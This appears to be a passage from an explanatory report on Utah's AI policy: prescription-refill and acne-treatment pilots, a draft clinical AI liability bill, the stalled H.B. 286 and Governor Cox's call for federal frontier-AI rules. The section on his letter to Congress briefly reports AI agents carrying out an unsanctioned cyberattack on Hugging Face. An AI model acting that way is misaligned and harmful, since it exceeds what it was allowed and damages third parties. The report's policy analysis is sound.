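The most serious clinical objection is that the pharmacy database records which drugs a patient has collected but doesn't reliably include blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. A patient with diabetes whose kidneys have begun to fail might keep collecting metformin on schedule, and nothing in the pharmacy record would show the problem.

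In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026), officials considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a telehealth visit. They instead recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reasons of those who decline. They argued that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information. Utah pharmacists can issue emergency refills from their own records, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and busy clinics approve requests in queues. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them.

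This argument about access is reasonable but has gaps. The officials concede that a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot treats. They also rely on a drug list that supposedly omits medicines needing routine laboratory tests, but the same memorandum proposes blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, or any of several drugs that prevent clots. Nonalgorithmic points out that the list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose safe use depends on blood tests. The officials also argue that physicians still review every refill, but that will stop being true if the pilot succeeds.

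The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery, and would refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The Office has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in headache medicines. Its published account of changes to the contract doesn't mention the proposed rules for blood thinners.

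According to the same account, Doctronic originally needed 250 refills in total to advance, so easy blood pressure renewals could have advanced every other drug too. Now each medication group has to reach 250 on its own.

The Office and Doctronic also disagreed about liability. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice waiver and lift the cap for renewals, and it now says that its contracts prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. But at the end of August, researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine, cited by Nonalgorithmic, still described terms that cap damages and force patients into individual arbitration. They may have been reading an older version, but if they weren't,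 the Office had not yet enforced its own condition.

The Office has also given outsiders a larger role. The Medical Board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on proposals. Third-party evaluators will vet new applications, and auditing firms and academic health organizations are to examine de-identified records of the AI's decisions. These steps address many of Mello's and the board's complaints, though they came after Doctronic had been treating patients for months.

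### An AI that starts treatment

Nolla's acne pilot goes further than any refill program because the AI diagnoses the patient and chooses the first treatment. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls it the first state-regulated path for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions. Unlike a refill, a new prescription doesn't start from a clinician's earlier judgment that the patient needs the drug.

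The Office has compensated by choosing acne, a condition for which treatment mistakes usually do little harm. Nolla's AI can prescribe only low-risk topical drugs, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, so it cannot prescribe pills such as isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. It must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The age limit excludes most teenagers, the group most associated with acne.

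At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Once Nolla's AI has matched the physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never missed a hard stop, the company can apply to have physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued. Later, physicians will check at least 10% of cases each month. A severe adverse event would pause the AI's independent work and return every case to physician review. The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, even though the task is harder. That may be sensible for a skin cream, but it would set a bad precedent for new prescriptions of stronger drugs.

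### How study has become law

In addition to the pilots, the Office studies a question for each learning agenda by consulting researchers, companies, lawyers and the public. The first, in 2024, concerned chatbots that people use for mental health support. At the time, nothing required these chatbots to disclose that they were not human or limited what their makers did with what users told them in confidence. According to the Office's *Utah Studies AI Before Regulating It*, the research helped inform H.B. 452 of 2025, which requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts targeted advertising and the use of personal data. The law also creates a safe harbor for companies that develop these tools responsibly. Alongside the law, the Office published guidance for therapists who use AI.

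In 2025 the Office studied ways to establish the provenance, or origin, of images, recordings and documents. Officials found that only some technical labels survive a screenshot, so a state that mandated the wrong method could give people false confidence. The findings informed H.B. 276 of 2026. That law lets people act against someone who uses AI to make intimate images of them without consent, and it sets requirements for digital provenance data, which helps viewers tell photographs from AI-generated images.

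The 2026 agenda covers healthcare, liability and AI agents that book, buy or negotiate for their users. A draft bill on clinical AI addresses both healthcare and liability. The Office posted it on November 24 with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the Office describes it as "not set in stone".

### The clinical AI draft

The draft sorts clinical AI by what happens before a clinician decides, as Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains:

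- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to act.
- A directive system acts first, following an approved protocol, and a provider checks what it did only later.
- An integrated autonomous system can make a diagnosis, give treatment or write a prescription with no meaningful review by a provider.

A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider judges the AI's output for that particular patient before the patient sees it, and has the power to change or reject it. A review doesn't count if it covers only a sample of outputs, happens afterward, or is done by a clinician with too many cases or too little time to judge them. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement.

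These definitions would fit the refill pilots closely. While a physician approves each refill, the AI is probably assistive. Once the physician reviews refills only afterward, the AI becomes at least directive and would need an agreement for as long as it ran. Since an agreement can last no more than 36 months, a successful product would eventually need either another change in the law or a return to physician approval of each refill. The Legislature would also have to extend the Office past July 2027.

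The draft's liability rules treat clinicians who rely on AI differently from the people and companies that control it. Using AI, or declining to use it, would not in itself be malpractice. The law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output had met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider could have detected the error. Hospitals and developers would not get this protection. For systems that act before a clinician reviews the case, anyone with the practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system could face a malpractice claim as a healthcare provider. A company in Doctronic's position would therefore have difficulty denying that it was practicing medicine. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of the liable parties, and no agreement with the Office could waive that liability.

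The presumption might give doctors worried about lawsuits a reason to go along with the software, even though the draft relies on their willingness to overrule it. It protects a doctor who follows a wrong output but apparently not one who rejects a correct one. Jurors may already be harsher on doctors who miss something the AI caught. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 49% when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

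## What does Cox think states should regulate, and what should Congress?

The clinical draft, like most of what Utah has enacted on AI, regulates how people use the technology, which Cox thinks is a proper role for states. He believes government should not tell companies how to develop AI, but may act when someone uses it in a way that hurts people, especially children. He has defended that distinction since 2025 against several federal attempts to limit state AI laws. In September 2026 he also asked Congress for rules on the development of the most powerful models, which makes it less clear exactly what he thinks government should regulate.

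### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the US House passed President Donald Trump's "big, beautiful" budget package, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A Senate version dropped the ban but limited $500 million in AI infrastructure grants to states that paused enforcement of their AI laws, according to Deseret News.

Cox warned in June that the package could undo Utah's laws, but he agreed that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would make the country fall behind in the global AI race. He hoped the final bill would protect Utah's "smart type of regulation" and prevent "the bad kind". Kirk Cullimore, the Republican state senator who sponsored most of Utah's AI laws, would have accepted federal conditions on "foundational regulations", meaning rules that restrict the kinds of technology that companies can develop. But he objected that the wording was broad enough to cover Utah's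 consumer laws too.

Cox and 16 other Republican governors signed a letter, published by the Republican Governors Association, that praised the budget bill but urged Congress to let states protect people from the misuse of AI. The letter cited Utah's disclosure law as an example. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) recounts.

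During that fight, Cox and Busse (2025) argued for Utah's model in *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the Office's job is to find ways to deal with AI's consequences without imposing "mandates on how AI systems are created and developed". They cited ElizaChat's agreement and the 2025 law on mental health chatbots as proof that the model works. But the only success they described for the law was that it passed unanimously and had broad support, which is little evidence that it protects anyone. They asked other states and federal agencies to consider Utah's approach and coordinate better, but they did not ask Congress to regulate frontier AI.

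### The pro-human initiative and Trump's order

Preemption returned in late 2025 as a proposed provision in the annual defense bill, and 12 Republican Utah legislators wrote to Congress to oppose it. Days later, at the state's AI summit on December 2, Cox said he would much prefer a Congress that could "actually pass a bill", but "if it is not going to function, then the states must act", as Cabrera reported. Part of his case for state authority therefore depends on Congress failing to act, though he treats protecting children as a state's job whatever Congress does.

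Cox also used the summit to launch his pro-human AI initiative, which holds that AI should be human-guided (people can understand it, hold it accountable and adapt it to their needs) and human-enhancing (it expands people's abilities). The state planned to spend $10 million on an accompanying workforce programme, with new courses in AI research, energy, semiconductors and quantum computing at schools and universities. This makes the initiative at least as much about economic development as about regulation. In February 2026 the state named a task force to carry it out. Cox said that AI had to stay human-guided and that "if we don't help create that paradigm, it won't happen", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026).

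On December 11, nine days after the summit, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, directed federal agencies to identify burdensome ones, and made some federal funding conditional on states limiting such laws. Shortly before Trump signed it, Cox posted that an order "focused on human flourishing" would strike a better balance by protecting children and strengthening American competitiveness.

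Utah's other Republican leaders disagreed about how much the order mattered. Representative Doug Fiefia called it an overreach that disregarded the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Cullimore thought Trump had California, Colorado and New York in mind. *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations* (Cabrera, 2025) reports that Cullimore was reassured by a passage in the order telling officials not to recommend that Congress preempt child safety laws.

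The order did not and could not repeal any of Utah's laws. Utah instead faced political pressure over a bill that had not yet become law. KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* reported that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had pointed out that an executive order cannot supersede a state law but an act of Congress could. The Commerce Department's report on state laws concentrated on the three states Cullimore had named. The White House also sent Congress a legislative framework that would preempt some state AI laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. By September 2026 nearly all the AI proposals in Congress had stalled.

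### What H.B. 286 would have required

Fiefia, a former Google employee, introduced the bill for the 2026 session. According to the substitute text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), its main duties fell on companies that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned, with their affiliates, at least $500 million a year. Such a company would have had to:

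- publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model would help cause a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did over $1 billion in damage;
- publish and follow a child protection plan, if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new model;
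- report safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, and tell law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger;
- send the Office regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.

The bill also prohibited misleading statements about risk and protected employees who reported dangers. A first violation could cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

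Fiefia argued that none of this applied to AI development. He told a House committee that companies would only have to "tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe", and the committee approved the bill unanimously. On the House floor he spoke about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. Raine's family is suing OpenAI.

### How the White House stopped it

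White House officials spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one official told him he could do nothing to make it acceptable. On February 12 they put their opposition in writing. The White House's one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) declares the administration "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gives no legal argument and suggests no amendment.

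Utah's legislators had to supply the reasons for the White House's opposition. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concern about a state telling the federal government what to do on national security, according to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* (Cabrera, 2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, also mentioned national security but did not explain the concern when a reporter asked. The bill partly addressed it by not counting lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk and by letting companies redact their published documents to protect national security.

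A more likely reason is that the bill resembled California's transparency law, which David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had criticized as part of a patchwork of state rules. If a conservative state had adopted similar requirements, the two laws together might have become the national standard by default. The order's child safety exception did little to help the bill, partly because much of H.B. 286 concerned catastrophes. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* also explains that the exception limited what officials should ask Congress to preempt, but did not exempt every state law that cites child safety.

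At a Politico event in Washington on February 19, Cox said "Regulation should be left to the states", according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*. He supported the administration's push for American AI and treated building a model to compete with China as a separate matter. But he said he would get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", and he expected the Supreme Court to back him.

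Those remarks defended Utah's right to pass such a law. Neither KUER nor Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* reports that Cox endorsed H.B. 286 or asked the House to pass it. His example also applied only to the child protection half of the bill. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, wrote to Cox and legislative leaders asking them to move the bill forward.

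The bill never reached Cox's desk. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" it, which holds a bill on the floor without a vote. The session ended on March 6 with no final vote. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo had created enough confusion "to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The timing supports her, since the bill had unanimous committee support in late January and stalled at about the time the White House started calling.

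The White House does not explain every bill that failed that session. Fiefia's other bill, H.B. 438, would have required companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, and barred sexual content and the promotion of suicide in those conversations. It addressed the harm Cox talks about most. The House passed it 68 to 1, but it fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

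### The letter to Congress

By September 2026 the debate had shifted from chatbots to the models themselves. OpenAI's AI agents had carried out an unsanctioned cyberattack on Hugging Face, a machine learning platform, and the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a global slowdown. On September 13 Cox said that the federal government needed "a much bigger role" and that Congress's response embarrassed him, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026).

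The next day he published an open letter asking Congress for "a consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI". KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* lists his requests: mandatory reporting of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, independent evaluation of the most advanced models, and a block on selling China the components it needs to build its own. He also urged the companies to "ensure model capability does not outpace controllability". He rejected a moratorium, meaning a halt to AI development rather than the ban on state laws he had fought in 2025.

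H.B. 286 had included both incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Cox was now asking Congress for much of what the White House had stopped Utah from enacting seven months earlier.

Trump took the opposite view the same day. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", that the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He also called the warnings that AI would destroy the world a "HOAX", according to Mondeaux (2026), in *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*. Other Republican governors were also asking for federal guardrails, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune thought Congress could address the gravest threats without slowing American companies, according to Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower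 protection*.

Boyd, Utah's AI director, sounded calmer than the governor. On September 15 he told a legislative committee that the Office was not recommending an "extinction threat plan". He thought AI systems far more capable than people would be dangerous, but said the technology had "not manifested in a way that's a real extinction level risk". When Representative Ken Ivory asked why he was not more worried, Boyd answered that such systems were probably far enough off that nobody yet knew how to prepare. He favored transparency because the recent hacking had involved models that the public could not use. He suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities.

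KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?*, which reported on the hearing, also quotes Senator Dan McCay, a Republican who doubted that government would "make things better". McCay said companies already face legal consequences if their technology causes harm, and he feared that too much oversight would let Chinese labs get ahead. His point about liability is weaker for frontier models than for ordinary products, because victims can sue only over harm they know about, and Boyd told the committee that no one knew whether companies had disclosed every incident.

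### The order on state agencies

Cox can decide how his own agencies use AI without the Legislature or Congress. On October 6, 2026, he signed an executive order applying the pro-human principles to state government, according to KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government*. Agencies are to look for cost-effective uses of AI, explain its role in their decisions, and have a person review automated determinations that affect someone's rights. All state employees are to receive training. The Department of Government Operations must also set up technical safeguards against cyberattacks and rogue AI agents.

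This is a clear case of regulating how AI is used, since the state is the user. The insistence on human review is stricter than the terms the Office has offered some health companies, whose AI may eventually renew prescriptions before a physician has looked at the request.

### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is the same product in every state, so its developer may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Cullimore complained that California, Colorado and New York were imposing their values on other Americans in this way. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to PYMNTS, and a company has to check each new law for conflicts with the others. Trump said investment would be impossible if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". That exaggerates what Utah proposed, because H.B. 286 would not have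 required developers to get approval before releasing a model. But preparing 50 sets of plans and reports can still take a company a lot of time, and Trump believes any delay helps China.

Cox accepts much of this. He conceded in 2025 that conflicting laws would make the country lose the race, and in his letter he asked for a national framework and limits on sales to China. He objects to removing state laws before Congress has replaced them. DeSantis called doing so an "AI amnesty". Fiefia also supports a national standard if Congress writes it. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that China was the White House's real concern, because Sacks had also pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia's chips there.

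States can also reduce the conflict themselves. H.B. 286 would have let the Office write alternative ways to comply if federal reporting rules were equivalent or stricter. Its similarity to California's law, which the White House apparently disliked, would have made it easier for companies to follow both laws.

This reply works well for consumer protection and children's safety, where states have long experience and the harm falls on their own residents. It is less persuasive for catastrophic risk, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease would also harm people outside Utah, and a state office with a small staff is poorly equipped to judge a developer's safety tests.

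Cox wants the framework to be a "national floor" and not a ceiling, according to Huntsman (2026), in *Governor Cox Calls On AI Framework*. A floor would still let all 50 states add their own requirements, so the proposal in his letter might not end the hodgepodge of state rules. Congress could avoid this by setting a single rule for how companies develop frontier models and only a minimum for how they treat customers and children. Cullimore already leaned toward this approach in 2025. Cox's hope that Congress would block "the bad kind" of state regulation suggests he might accept it too.

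### Has Cox changed his mind?

On one reading, Cox has consistently held that states should regulate how AI is used and Congress should regulate frontier development. He spent 2025 defending the states' role before turning to that of Congress. His remarks in February 2026 fit this reading, since he distinguished model development and competition with China from what companies sell to children in Utah. Other governors have since taken a similar position. *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the National Governors Association called for a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children.

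Cox's earlier principle applied to government in general. Yet nine months after putting it to technology executives at the December 2025 summit, he wanted Congress to require independent evaluation of frontier models. He could answer that evaluations and incident reports leave the design to the company. But Fiefia defended H.B. 286 in almost the same words, and if that defense is sound, Cox's principle gave him no reason to withhold support from the bill.

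His view of the danger also seems to have changed. In 2025 he and Busse mentioned "existential concerns" while warning that regulators might overreach. According to the summary in InternetUA's *Губернатор Юти Кокс закликав Конгрес США активніше обговорювати ризики ШІ* (2026), he said in the September 2026 interview that the chance of an existential-scale event was rising faster than people had expected. The most plausible reading is that Cox has been consistent about what states may do, especially for children, but has changed his mind about what Washington should do. After AI agents attacked a real company, he went from wanting Washington to leave Utah's laws alone to wanting it to regulate frontier developers.

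That attack also shows a weakness in the distinction between development and use. The models involved were not available to the public, so a law that covered only products available to customers would not have covered them. H.B. 286 would have covered models that developers used internally. The distinction is also unclear for consumer products, because a company told to keep sexual content away from minors may have to change how it trains or filters its model. Fiefia has said he will keep refining his approach, and the next session begins in January 2027. If the bill is revived, Cox would have to say whether a state may ask frontier developers for the same reports he wants Congress to demand.
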